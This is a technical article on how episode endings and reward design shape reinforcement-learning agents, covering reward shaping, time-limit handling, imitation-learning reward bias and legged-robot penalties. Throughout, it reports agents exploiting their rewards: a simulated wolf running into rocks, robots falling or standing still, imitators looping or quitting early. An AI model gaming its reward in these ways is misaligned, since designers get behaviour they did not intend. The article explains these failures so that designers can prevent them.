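In an episodic task, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish, and it depends on where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, each one step away. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state with zero potential, the agent gets 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. It therefore prefers the ending with zero reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. Nearly every discount factor used in practice is far above that.

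Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state the episode stops in, even if it stops only because time ran out. The extra return is then −Φ(s₀) again, whichever ending the agent reaches. An earlier proposal was to leave the last step unshaped, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the potential of the state before the ending no longer cancels.

This rule also explains why adding a constant is harmless in tasks without terminal states but not in tasks with them. As Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). *Relative Value Learning* (2026) also calls constant offsets a special case of potential-based shaping, and proves that they leave preferences between actions unchanged. The proof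 assumes that the value of every state rises by the same amount, which is impossible if there is a terminal state, because its value is fixed at zero.

Suppose c is −0.1 and γ is 0.99. The corresponding potential is 10, so each ordinary step gives 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1. If the potential drops to zero at the end, the last step gives 0 − 10 = −10. This equals the discounted total of a 0.1 penalty on every step forever, so ending the episode no longer avoids any of the penalty. An ordinary per-step penalty doesn't include this final −10, which gives the agent a reason to end the episode early.

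Adding the charge would stop the penalty from favoring the pit, but also from favoring a shorter route to the goal. Designers usually add a per-step penalty to rank faster behavior higher. Potential-based shaping cannot do this because it preserves the original ranking. Designers have to change the ranking deliberately and then check that the change does not also favor quitting.

### What shaping does to a learner

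Even when the best policy stays the same, shaping can change which policy an agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates are higher by the potential. A constant penalty corresponds to a positive potential, so it acts like optimistic initial estimates. When the learner first tries an action, the result is worse than it estimated, which makes untried actions look better. A per-step penalty can therefore help an agent explore, even though it also makes ending the episode more attractive.

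Müller and Kudenko saw shaping mislead a learner in a grid where every step gave −1, episodes stopped after 250 steps, and the goal was the only real ending. They shifted the potential to cancel the −1 on ordinary steps. With γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of zero, that shift adds 20 points to the step that ends an episode. They followed the rule of setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stopped, so episodes that ran out of time also got the 20 points. Some runs then got stuck moving back and forth into the square where an earlier episode had been cut off. Runs in this setting either learned the route very quickly or not at all within the training budget.

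The guarantee about the best policy still holds. With unlimited training, random moves would eventually take the agent to the real goal often enough to correct its estimates. Müller and Kudenko suggest that longer episodes could also help, and did not see the problem when they tested neural-network learners on two standard control tasks.

Setting the final potential to zero has another drawback, which Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*. If only the goal gives a reward, every episode that misses the goal ends up with the same return, so the agent can't tell from these returns whether it is getting closer.

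Their solution uses two learners. One chooses the actions and receives shaping rewards without the correction at the end. The other learns from the same experience but with the original rewards, and they keep its policy. The shaping rewards can then distort which states the agent visits without changing what counts as success. This works only with algorithms that can learn about one policy while following another, such as Q-learning.

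### The constant missing from learned rewards

Instead of writing the reward themselves, designers can show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, ask which clip is better, and train a model to produce rewards that fit the answers. Knox and colleagues show that the standard version of this method cannot determine the constant added to every reward.

It assumes that people's choices depend on each clip's total reward. If clip A has a total of R_A and clip B a total of R_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

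1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If the model gives two clips total rewards of 3 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 88%. If both clips are ten steps long and the model adds 5 to every reward, the totals become 53 and 51, and the probability is still 88% because it depends only on the difference between the totals. A reward function therefore fits comparisons between clips of equal length equally well with any constant added, and collecting more of these comparisons does not help determine the constant.

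The missing constant does no harm if the agent trains in episodes of fixed length, but in variable-length episodes it can change which behavior is best. Suppose a model has learned the rewards for the goal and the pit perfectly except for the constant, and episodes last at most 100 steps. For a skilled robot, going to the goal is the best policy only if the constant is between −0.61 and 0.125. Below that range the robot should head for the pit, and above it the robot should wander until time runs out. The people's answers are equally consistent with constants in all three ranges.

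Knox and colleagues met this problem in their experiments. People judged clips from a delivery task in which reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either event ended the episode. Rewards learned under the standard assumption performed "catastrophically poorly" in episodic grid worlds until the researchers added a stopgap correction. The same thing happened with simulated answers, so careless human judges cannot fully explain it.

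The most common precaution is to make every episode the same length. The software library imitation, which is used for learning from demonstrations and preferences, raises an error by default if someone tries to train its reward-learning algorithms on variable-length episodes. According to its documentation, most tasks with variable-length episodes are easy to convert. The conversion slows training because the agent spends more time in situations where its actions no longer make much difference, such as after a fall.

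Variable-length episodes can also make a poor learned reward look good. In CartPole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole, the episode ends when the pole tips too far, so any positive constant teaches the agent to balance, even if the reward model has learned nothing about poles. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches a hilltop, so any negative constant favors reaching the top. According to the documentation for the imitation library, reward learning in these two tasks requires only "a single bit: the sign of the reward". The rest of the information about the task comes from the designer's rule for ending the episode. Methods that learn rewards from demonstrations can also be biased toward rewards of one sign.

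A constant added to every reward is less of a concern when language models are trained from human preferences in the usual way, which Knox and colleagues describe as using segments of a single step. If that step is a whole answer and also the whole episode, the constant raises every answer's score by the same amount, regardless of length.

Comparisons can reveal the constant if some of the clips include the end of an episode. If an episode ends four steps into a ten-step clip, the remaining six steps can be counted as having zero reward. The clip's total then includes the constant six fewer times than the total of a clip that runs for all ten steps, so the predicted preference between them depends on the constant. Even this may not be enough if people always choose the clip with the higher total, because their answers then show only which total is larger, not by how much. Knox and colleagues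 construct tasks in which two rewards with different best policies would lead such people to give identical answers.

A proposed alternative to the assumption about total reward is that people's preferences depend on regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best available one. If adding a constant makes the pit the best destination, steps toward the goal become mistakes and their regret rises. This changes the preferences the model predicts, so people's answers can rule that constant out. In the delivery task, the regret model predicted people's choices better than the standard model and led to policies that served the intended goal better. However, it assumes that people can recognize a good decision, which is less likely in tasks they don't know well.

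## What a learning algorithm assumes after an episode ends

Adding a constant to every reward shifts the value of every state except a terminal one, which stays at zero. In most learning programs, that zero comes from an exception in the update rule. After each step, the learner compares its estimate of the current state's value with a target:

r + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has moved to, and V(s′) is the learner's estimate of the value of s′. Estimating one value from another estimate is called bootstrapping. If s′ is terminal, the learner drops the second term, so the target is r.

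Assigning zero value to what follows an ending is correct if nothing after it matters. But it also gives the agent a reason to end the episode if the other values are negative and to keep it going if they are positive, even when the designer intended neither. The designer may have ended the episode only to protect a robot's motors, and may have chosen the sign of the rewards for convenience.

### A test with three states

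*DERAIL* includes two tiny tasks that test how learning algorithms handle early termination. The agent starts in one state and can only move to a second. From there it can go back or move to a third state, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode stops after ten steps. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−.

An agent that leaves at the first opportunity takes two steps, for a total of 2 in EarlyTerm+ or −2 in EarlyTerm−. One that goes back and forth until time runs out gets 10 or −10. The best policy is therefore to stay in EarlyTerm+ and leave in EarlyTerm−, and a learner that receives these rewards can learn this policy through the update rule. In EarlyTerm−, leaving from the second state has a target of −1, while going back loses 1 point and then at least 2 more, for a total of −3 at best.

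Programs that had to infer the reward from demonstrations did much worse. Two of the three tested implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a popular method for copying an expert, matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random moves in EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. The demonstrations showed the expert continuing the episode in one task and ending it in the other, yet each program had the same bias in both tasks.

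A program that learned from preferences was erratic, matching the expert in some runs and doing no better than random in others. It compared clips of equal length and did not account for endings. The program therefore could not learn the constant in every reward from these comparisons, and that constant was the only thing to learn in these tasks. As a result, the agent followed whatever random reward the program had started with.

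### What to assume after a failure

In Kobayashi's pendulum simulation, the agent failed to learn under negative rewards. Kobayashi calls the value of zero assumed after an episode ends an overestimate in such cases. That judgment is based on what the designer wanted rather than the reward as written.

Kobayashi also tested for the problem on a real robot, a chain of five actuators hanging from a bar that had to learn to swing in unison. The reward was always negative, and an episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the algorithm assumed a value of zero after failure, the robot learned to overload its motors as quickly as possible.

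When the algorithm treated the failure as an ordinary step and kept bootstrapping, the robot no longer benefited from failing. It still kept overloading its motors, because the reward didn't depend on current and gave it no reason to use less. The only version that learned the task deliberately underestimated the value after an ending. Kobayashi ran just three trials of each method, but the result with continued bootstrapping shows that removing an incentive to fail doesn't give the agent an incentive to avoid failure.

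If the algorithm assumes a low value after an episode that ends in success, the learner keeps searching for something better even though it has already reached the goal. One of Kobayashi's two algorithms learned a simulated reaching task more slowly for this reason.

### When the clock ends the episode

If a learner assumes zero future reward after a time-limit cutoff as well as after a true ending, it gets conflicting targets for the same state. The target is r + γV(s′) if time remains and r alone if the limit has just been reached, so the learner's value estimate settles somewhere between the two.

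*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) formalized the remedy of bootstrapping at cutoffs under the name partial-episode bootstrapping. In one demonstration, an agent started at a random place in a grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and another worth 20 in the opposite corner. The agent lost 1 point for each move and nothing for standing still, and episodes lasted at most three steps.

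A standard learner headed for the nearest goal even when it was too far away to reach in time. A learner that could see the time remaining went to a goal if it could get there and otherwise stood still. A learner that bootstrapped at the cutoff always went for the 50-point goal, however far away it was. Standing still is right if the agent really has only three steps, but a mistake if the limit exists just to make training convenient.

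The same distinction affected a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. When episodes ended after 300 steps and the robot could see a clock, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, because the fall came after the episode ended. A learner that couldn't see the clock and didn't discount later rewards sometimes stayed in place and collected the survival bonus. With bootstrapping at cutoffs, the robot learned from training episodes of only 200 steps to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

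Mishandled cutoffs also interfere with learning from stored experience. Episodes run out at different times as the agent improves, so old records become misleading. Pardo and colleagues found that a larger store of past experience badly slowed ordinary Q-learning in a maze with a penalty of 1 point per step. Bootstrapping at cutoffs removed nearly all of the slowdown. Reda and colleagues later reported that the same change brought significant gains in simulated walking tasks, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, two robots that often reached the time limit.

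For years, common software made the mistake easy. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, reported the end of an episode with a single flag called "done", and programs had to check elsewhere whether time had run out. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the two kinds of ending correctly (DQN is a widely used form of Q-learning with a neural network). The foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, also stated in its *v0.25.0 Release notes* that most implementations of deep reinforcement learning were wrong on this point.

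Version 0.26 replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The correct target is now

r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′)

where "terminated" is 1 at a true ending and 0 otherwise. The developers had considered a flag that would also work with old programs. They rejected it because those programs would have kept running with the error, and nobody would have had a reason to fix them.

Someone still has to decide which endings the flags should treat as part of the task. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot going out of bounds as a possible truncation. If the agent in Irpan's story had trained under that rule, leaving the room would not have canceled the penalties it expected later. But it would have had to estimate those penalties without ever seeing what happens outside, and like Kobayashi's robot, it would have had no new reason to stay in.

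### A discriminator's score as a reward

Adversarial imitation learning provides the clearest evidence that the zero convention can override the demonstrations a designer gives an agent. GAIL and related methods train the agent together with a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent is rewarded for steps that resemble the expert's, so it learns to imitate the demonstrations.

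Someone has to choose a formula that turns D into a reward. Three are common:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards are higher for steps that look more like the expert's. But the first is never negative, so an agent gains by prolonging the episode even if it imitates the expert poorly. The second is never positive, so even a nearly perfect imitator gains by ending the episode.

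*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of the first problem. An expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. An agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal.

The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so the best possible discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, which gives D = 2/3. The expert never moves back, so D is 0 for that step. With the always-positive formula, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the two returns are:

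- direct route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- route with a loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The discriminator correctly classifies the backward step as unlike the expert, but the lowest reward it can give that step is zero. The agent then receives a second reward for moving from 1 to 2, which is much larger than the loss from reaching the goal later.

This bias can also make an imitation method look better than it is. In Hopper, where the task is to keep going without falling, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5. The agent saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward on every step. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, which was more than a policy trained directly to copy the expert's actions scored.

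The same formula failed completely on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another. People had provided 600 demonstrations using a virtual reality headset and a hand controller. The arm was meant to finish quickly, but finishing also ended its positive rewards.

The third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but early in training most are negative, because the agent's steps are easy to tell from the expert's and D is therefore low. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents often learned to finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

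### Giving the ending a learned reward

Their remedy was to stop assuming that endings are worth zero. They kept the textbook's terminal state that leads back to itself, known as an absorbing state, but let the discriminator score it. The training program adds it to both the expert's recordings and the agent's, marked by an extra number in the state description. If the absorbing state has a reward of r_a on every step, the last real step of an episode has a return of

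r + γr_a/(1 − γ)

Suppose the expert finishes its task and spends the rest of the time in the absorbing state, and the discriminator gives that state D = 0.6. With the third formula, r_a is 0.41, and at γ = 0.99 ending the episode adds about 40 points. If the expert rarely falls and the discriminator gives the state D = 0.1, ending the episode subtracts about 218. The demonstrations now determine whether ending the episode is rewarded or penalized. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations.

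Kostrikov and colleagues found that using this formula directly was much less stable than letting the learner estimate the value of the absorbing state step by step. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) later made a direct calculation work for methods that learn action values without a separate discriminator. IQ-Learn, the leading method of that kind, still set the value of endings to zero. LS-IQ keeps its rewards within fixed bounds, which probably makes the direct calculation more stable. Its largest improvements came in tasks with absorbing states.

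Even with absorbing states, an episode's ending reveals information about the task. According to the documentation for the imitation library, correcting the bias only lets every algorithm use that information equally well.

Some designers choose the sign of the reward to suit the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) notes that positive rewards can teach a robot to "stay alive" instead of finishing a manipulation task. It describes calculating an upper limit for the learned reward and subtracting it, so that the reward at every step is negative. This makes sense where success is the only way to end an episode. If failure also ends the episode, the agent can escape the negative rewards by failing.

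### Rewards that can be positive or negative

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested that situation in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode before time ran out. The other three could also end in failure. GoToDoor ended when the agent opened any of four doors, but only the red one counted as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent had to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ended the episode whether or not the red one was already open. In DistShift, the agent could fall into lava.

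The agents learned from 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. The table shows how often they completed the task:

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Same negative reward on every step | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
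| Neutral (either sign) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With positive rewards, agents kept every episode going until the time limit in all five worlds. Jena and colleagues explain this with an idealized discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for any other. An agent can follow the expert until the last step, then alternate between wrong and right actions forever. It loses R at that step but earns R one step later, three steps later, five steps later and so on. Discounted to the last step, these later rewards total γR/(1 − γ²). That is at least the R it lost whenever the discount factor γ is 0.618 or higher, as it nearly always is in practice.

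The agent given the same negative reward on every step had an incentive to finish early but no information from the expert. It still solved Empty perfectly, because every early ending there is a success. In GoToDoor, it succeeded in 38% of test runs, somewhat more than the 25% an agent would get by always choosing the nearest door.

In the same task, agents with the ordinary negative reward finished sooner on average than those with the neutral one but succeeded slightly less often (93% versus 97%). Jena and colleagues take this as a sign that some were ending episodes early without completing the task. The evidence is weak, since the difference in success is only about two runs in 60. The gap of about seven runs in DistShift is more convincing.

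The learned absorbing state did worst in GoToDoor because it represents every ending the same way. Once the discriminator learns that experts open a door and enter this state, opening the wrong door leads to the same large reward. This is a limitation of the method, although Jena and colleagues tested their own version, which used a different learning algorithm from the original.

Jena and colleagues' neutral reward is the third formula in the earlier table, which Kostrikov and colleagues say made beginners quit early. The two findings are compatible. Jena and colleagues show that following the expert has the highest return when a discriminator gives R for expert actions and −R for others, but a beginner that mostly receives −R can still do better by stopping. This matters more in a walking task, where the agent has to keep its balance for a thousand steps, than in a grid the expert crosses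 in ten. Kostrikov and colleagues used the same formula in their method, but combined it with a learned reward for the absorbing state.

### Removing the end signal

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without using the game score. The reward was the error in the agent's prediction of what would happen next, so unfamiliar situations gave more reward. Because this error is never negative, the researchers worried that setting the value after death to zero would give the agent a reason to stay alive even if nothing around it was interesting.

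That would have made the results hard to interpret, because staying alive is often enough to score well. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end signal. When the player dies, their learner bootstraps from the start of the next game, so death is "just another transition to the agent".

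The agents still avoided dying. A new game begins with scenes they have seen many times and can predict well, so they earn little reward for a while after restarting. Curious agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the program encoded the picture, and did worse than random in a few. The training setup resembles the later continuing tasks of Wan and colleagues, where the penalty for restarting determined how often robots fell, except that here the low reward after a restart takes the place of that penalty.

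An agent can become reckless if its learning algorithm ignores the future steps lost to a failure and nothing else penalizes failing. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found this problem in contrastive reinforcement learning, which teaches an agent to reach goals by treating the states it later reached as examples of success. After a fall there are no later states, so the algorithm draws its examples from the steps before the fall and gives them full weight.

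The size of the error depends on how soon the failure comes. At γ = 0.99, the next ten steps make up about 10% of the discounted future, and the next 300 make up 95%. An action followed by ten steps and a crash should therefore get about a tenth the weight of one followed by 300 safe steps, but the standard algorithm gives both the same weight. Simulated robots learned to rush to a goal and then fall over or hit a wall. In other cases, training got stuck on behavior that kept failing.

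The correction restores the proper weights and adds an estimate of how much of the future the agent is likely to survive. It needs no information beyond whether each episode ended in failure. In nine of 12 navigation and walking tasks, the corrected agents spent much more time at the goal than the originals. In the other three, they spent about as much time there or more.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar states

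In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out actions itself. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions and states that seldom or never appear in the data. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that this pessimism can keep an agent alive even when the rewards are completely wrong.

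"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" reports experiments that replaced the correct rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the correct rewards' negatives. The experiments trained about 16,000 agents. On several Hopper datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards moved well and stayed upright longer than the policies that generated the data. Some outperformed agents trained on the correct rewards.

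A small grid world shows how this can happen. The agent's goal is to reach a key, and touching lava is a failure. In the recorded data, episodes ended as soon as the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The algorithm starts by assigning the lowest possible value to anything it has no data about, and it subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n for an action that appears n times in the data. An action recorded 100 times gets a tenth of the penalty of one recorded once. There is no data on what follows the lava, so it gets the lowest value. Only the path to the key has data all the way to the end, so the agent takes it whichever wrong reward it was given.

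This treats a missing future as the worst possible outcome, instead of counting it as zero as usual. For Hopper and a two-legged walker, Li, Misra and colleagues had to remove the recorded terminal steps before training on wrong rewards. If those steps had stayed in, a fall would presumably have counted as zero again, and because reversed rewards are mostly negative, falling quickly could have looked like the best option.

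The paper also proves a more general result. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the recorded reward while keeping the agent within situations the data covers. If every way of staying within those situations also does well at the real task, the recorded reward hardly matters. The paper calls this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct", and it depends on what the data contains.

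The effect largely disappeared for HalfCheetah, a running robot. Its recorded episodes all lasted 1,000 steps, so the data couldn't link longer episodes to better behavior, and agents trained with wrong rewards usually did no better than direct copies of the recorded behavior. The effect was also weaker in datasets collected from many different policies, which included many ways to survive without doing well. It also depended on the algorithm, and CQL, a popular method, almost always failed with wrong rewards on the two-legged walker.

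Designers can use pessimism deliberately by choosing what to leave out of the data. In a set of safety tasks, Li, Misra and colleagues deleted every recorded step that incurred a safety cost and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting agents performed about as well as the best specialized safety methods and generally kept costs low, except in tasks about moving in a circle. But if the recordings favor the wrong behavior, a pessimistic agent may stay close to it even when the reward is correct.

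## Ending the episode early to escape a penalty on every step

In the best-known story of an agent quitting to escape a penalty on every step, a simulated wolf ran into rocks instead of chasing sheep. Most accounts of it are second-hand. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, relays a Chinese article and a video by one of the game's designers, who goes by Sdust.

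A wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 point for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 points for every second without a catch. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. Running into a rock killed the wolf, which stopped the time penalty.

Suppose a game lasts at most 30 seconds and ends with the first catch. A wolf that hits a rock after 2 seconds scores −1.2, one that chases sheep without success scores −3, and one that makes a catch after 10 seconds scores 9. Chasing then scores better on average only if the wolf succeeds in more than 15% of its chases. A beginner below that rate does better by hitting the rock, like the beginner that did better by falling into a pit than by trying for the goal.

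Sdust later said the main problem was too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep when the designers trained it longer. If the rewards stayed the same, catching sheep was always the better strategy, and hitting the rock was better only for a wolf that couldn't yet hunt. The scores are enough to explain what the wolf did, though many users of the Chinese social network Weibo saw their own burnout in it.

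### A pendulum driven out of bounds

The wolf's designers had no way to plot every policy it might have learned. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, studied a task small enough for that. A motor has to balance a pendulum upright, and its policy has one adjustable number, θ (theta):

torque = θ × α

α is the pendulum's angle from upright, in radians. A negative θ pushes the pendulum toward upright, and a positive θ pushes it away. The penalty at each step is α² plus the square of the torque, and the learner tries to minimize the total penalty over an episode.

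The best value of θ is about −0.1, which roughly cancels gravity. There is also a false optimum near zero, where the pendulum hangs straight down and the motor does nothing. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare it to a simulated humanoid that lies on the ground to save effort, which easily happens when the penalty on effort is too large.

Designers often prevent this with early termination, which ends an episode as soon as the agent leaves the region where it is supposed to stay. Hämäläinen and colleagues ended episodes when the pendulum was more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees) from upright. This removed the optimum at the hanging position, which the pendulum could no longer reach, but it created a new one at θ = 0.5, where the motor drives the pendulum out of bounds to end the episode and stop the penalties.

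We can work out roughly why from the published equations. The table is for a pendulum that starts at rest, 0.5 radians from upright, in an episode of at most 200 steps. The last column subtracts a survival bonus of 2 from the cost of every step that doesn't end the episode.

| θ | Effect of the motor | Steps | Total cost | Cost after bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Cancels gravity | 200 | 27 | −373 |
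| −0.05 | Cancels half of gravity | 108 | 131 | −83 |
| 0 | None | 70 | 82 | −56 |
| 0.5 | Pushes the pendulum outward | 27 | 40 | −12 |
| 1 | Pushes it outward harder | 20 | 48 | 10 |

Without the bonus, the cost has two local minima. Balancing is the lower one, at 27. But for a learner that starts with the motor off, at a cost of 82, pushing the pendulum outward lowers the cost and pushing it gently back raises it. If the learner adjusts θ in small steps, it moves toward 0.5 and settles there. Beyond 0.5, the pendulum leaves even sooner, but the extra torque adds more cost than the shorter episode saves.

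The ridge comes from controllers that resist gravity too weakly. They slow the pendulum's fall without preventing it, so it spends more steps at penalized angles before it goes out of bounds. A partly improved controller therefore scores worse than one that doesn't resist at all.

With the bonus, the cost falls all the way from θ = 1 to θ = −0.1. Every extra step before the fall now improves the score, so a weak attempt to balance does better than none. Hämäläinen and colleagues likewise found that a survival bonus removed the false optimum, and they recommend penalizing the final step as an alternative.

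When the pendulum starts farther from upright, ending the episode early can be the better choice. From 1 radian, the same calculation gives a total penalty of about 41 for driving it out of bounds at θ = 0.5 and about 72 for the controller at −0.1. The penalty per step is higher at the larger angle, and a controller that only cancels gravity brings the pendulum back slowly.

Another way to remove the incentive is to convert the costs into rewards that are never negative. Hämäläinen and colleagues used

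reward = e^(−α²) + e^(−torque²)

on each step, which gives 2 points for standing upright with the motor off. A hanging pendulum still gets almost exactly 1 point, all of it for saving effort, so this reward pays half the maximum for doing nothing. Early termination solves that problem by keeping the pendulum away from the hanging position, and the positive rewards keep termination from becoming attractive. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest the combination as a default because it needs no carefully chosen bonus or penalty.

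However, the exponential rewards slowed the search in a separate test that looked for the best sequence of torques. Squared costs punish a large error severely even if it lasts only one step, whereas with an exponential reward the agent can lose no more than the maximum reward for that step. It can therefore neglect one part of the task for a while and lose little reward.

The pendulum plots show that the trap exists, but Hämäläinen and colleagues did not measure how often training falls into it. Adding termination made little difference in their torque search. It made the optimization landscape smoother for a simulated humanoid whose episodes ended when any body part except the feet touched the ground. They still call termination a "double-edged sword" when the reward mixes positive and negative terms, as rewards for walking robots usually do.

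### Why a walking robot might fall on purpose

A designer who rewards a robot only for moving at the right speed may get a gait that shakes, stamps and overheats the motors. The usual response is to add penalties. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py*, the settings of a program for training legged robots in simulation, has adjustable weights for penalties on torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes between actions, collisions, stumbling and several other faults. The reward for following a speed command is

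e^(−error²/0.25)

so it can never exceed 1 before weighting, while penalties on squared quantities can grow much larger. Random early movements tend to follow commands badly and incur many penalties at once.

A legged robot early in training might earn 0.3 points per step for following commands and lose 0.7 in penalties, for a total of −0.4. If an episode lasts 20 seconds at 50 steps per second and the discount factor is 0.99, staying up for the whole episode returns about −40, while falling after ten steps and ending the episode returns about −3.8. LeggedGym-Ex sets the penalty for ending an episode to zero by default, so without another safeguard, this robot would get a much higher return by falling.

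Designers have four common ways to prevent this. Let G be the positive reward on a step and P the penalties:

- clipping replaces G − P with max(0, G − P)
- exponential scaling replaces it with G × e^(−P)
- a survival bonus adds b to every step, which gives G − P + b
- a fall penalty leaves G − P alone but subtracts F when the robot falls.

The table compares the first three on a skilled step, a clumsy step and a violent step, such as one where the robot slams its leg into the ground.

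| Step | G | P | G − P | Clipped | Exponential | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 1.7 |
| Clumsy | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Violent | 0.3 | 2.0 | −1.7 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.7 |

### What clipping and exponential scaling lose

LeggedGym-Ex has a setting named "only_positive_rewards", on by default, that clips any negative step reward to zero. The robot therefore never gains by ending the episode.

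But the clumsy and violent steps now have the same reward, although one has nearly three times the penalty of the other. Once the penalties on a step equal its positive reward, further damage on that step doesn't lower the reward. If every step an untrained agent tries has a negative total, every reward is zero, and the agent has nothing to learn from until it happens to try a step with a positive total.

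Clipping each step's reward at zero can also reward a robot for concentrating its penalties in a few steps. Suppose two steps each earn a positive reward of 1 and share a combined penalty of 1.6. If the penalty is spread evenly, the clipped rewards are 0.2 and 0.2, for a total of 0.4. If it all falls on one step, they are 0 and 1, for a total of 1. Without clipping, the total is 0.4 either way, so the robot has no reason to prefer bursts of violent movement.

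Exponential scaling preserves the order of the three steps in the table. It still favors concentrating the penalty in bursts, though less strongly. The same two steps total 1.20 with all of the penalty on one step and 0.90 with it spread evenly.

Multiplying also makes the penalties matter less when the robot is doing badly at its main task. Raising the penalties from 0 to 2 lowers a robot's reward by 0.78 if its positive reward is 0.9, but by less than 0.02 if its positive reward is 0.02. A robot can therefore learn to follow commands before it learns to move gently, which may be what the designer wants. But a robot that has stopped following commands gains almost no reward by moving gently.

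### When a survival bonus pays for standing still

A survival bonus preserves the differences in reward between steps, but the designer has to choose its size. In the example, the bonus must be at least 0.4 to keep the clumsy robot from benefiting from a fall, and at least 1.7 for the violent one.

A large bonus creates a new problem because it pays a robot for standing still. If the command is to walk at 1 meter per second, a motionless robot gets a speed reward of e^(−4), or about 0.02. Suppose it never falls while standing, and that walking gives 0.7 per step but carries a 2% risk of falling at each step. The discounted returns are then

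- standing: (0.02 + b)/0.01
- walking: (0.7 + b)/0.0298.

The denominator is larger for walking because the robot often falls and loses later rewards. Without a bonus, the better robot's return is 23 for walking and 2 for standing. A bonus of 0.4, just enough to stop the clumsy robot from falling deliberately, raises these returns to 37 and 42, so the better robot now does best by standing still.

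The two options are equal when the bonus is about 0.32. For a robot that has improved enough to fall only once in a thousand steps, the threshold is about 6.8. So the same bonus can be harmless for a good walker but prevent a poor one from becoming good. This may be why Reda and colleagues' walker did nothing but balance when its bonus was 5.

A penalty for falling can have the same effect. It has to be about 40 points to make a deliberate fall worse than continuing at −0.4 per step. With that penalty, the robot with a 2% risk of falling on each step loses an average of 0.8 points per step to falls and gains 0.7 from walking. Its return from walking drops to −3.4, so standing still is again better. Some robots stop before obstacles for a similar reason.

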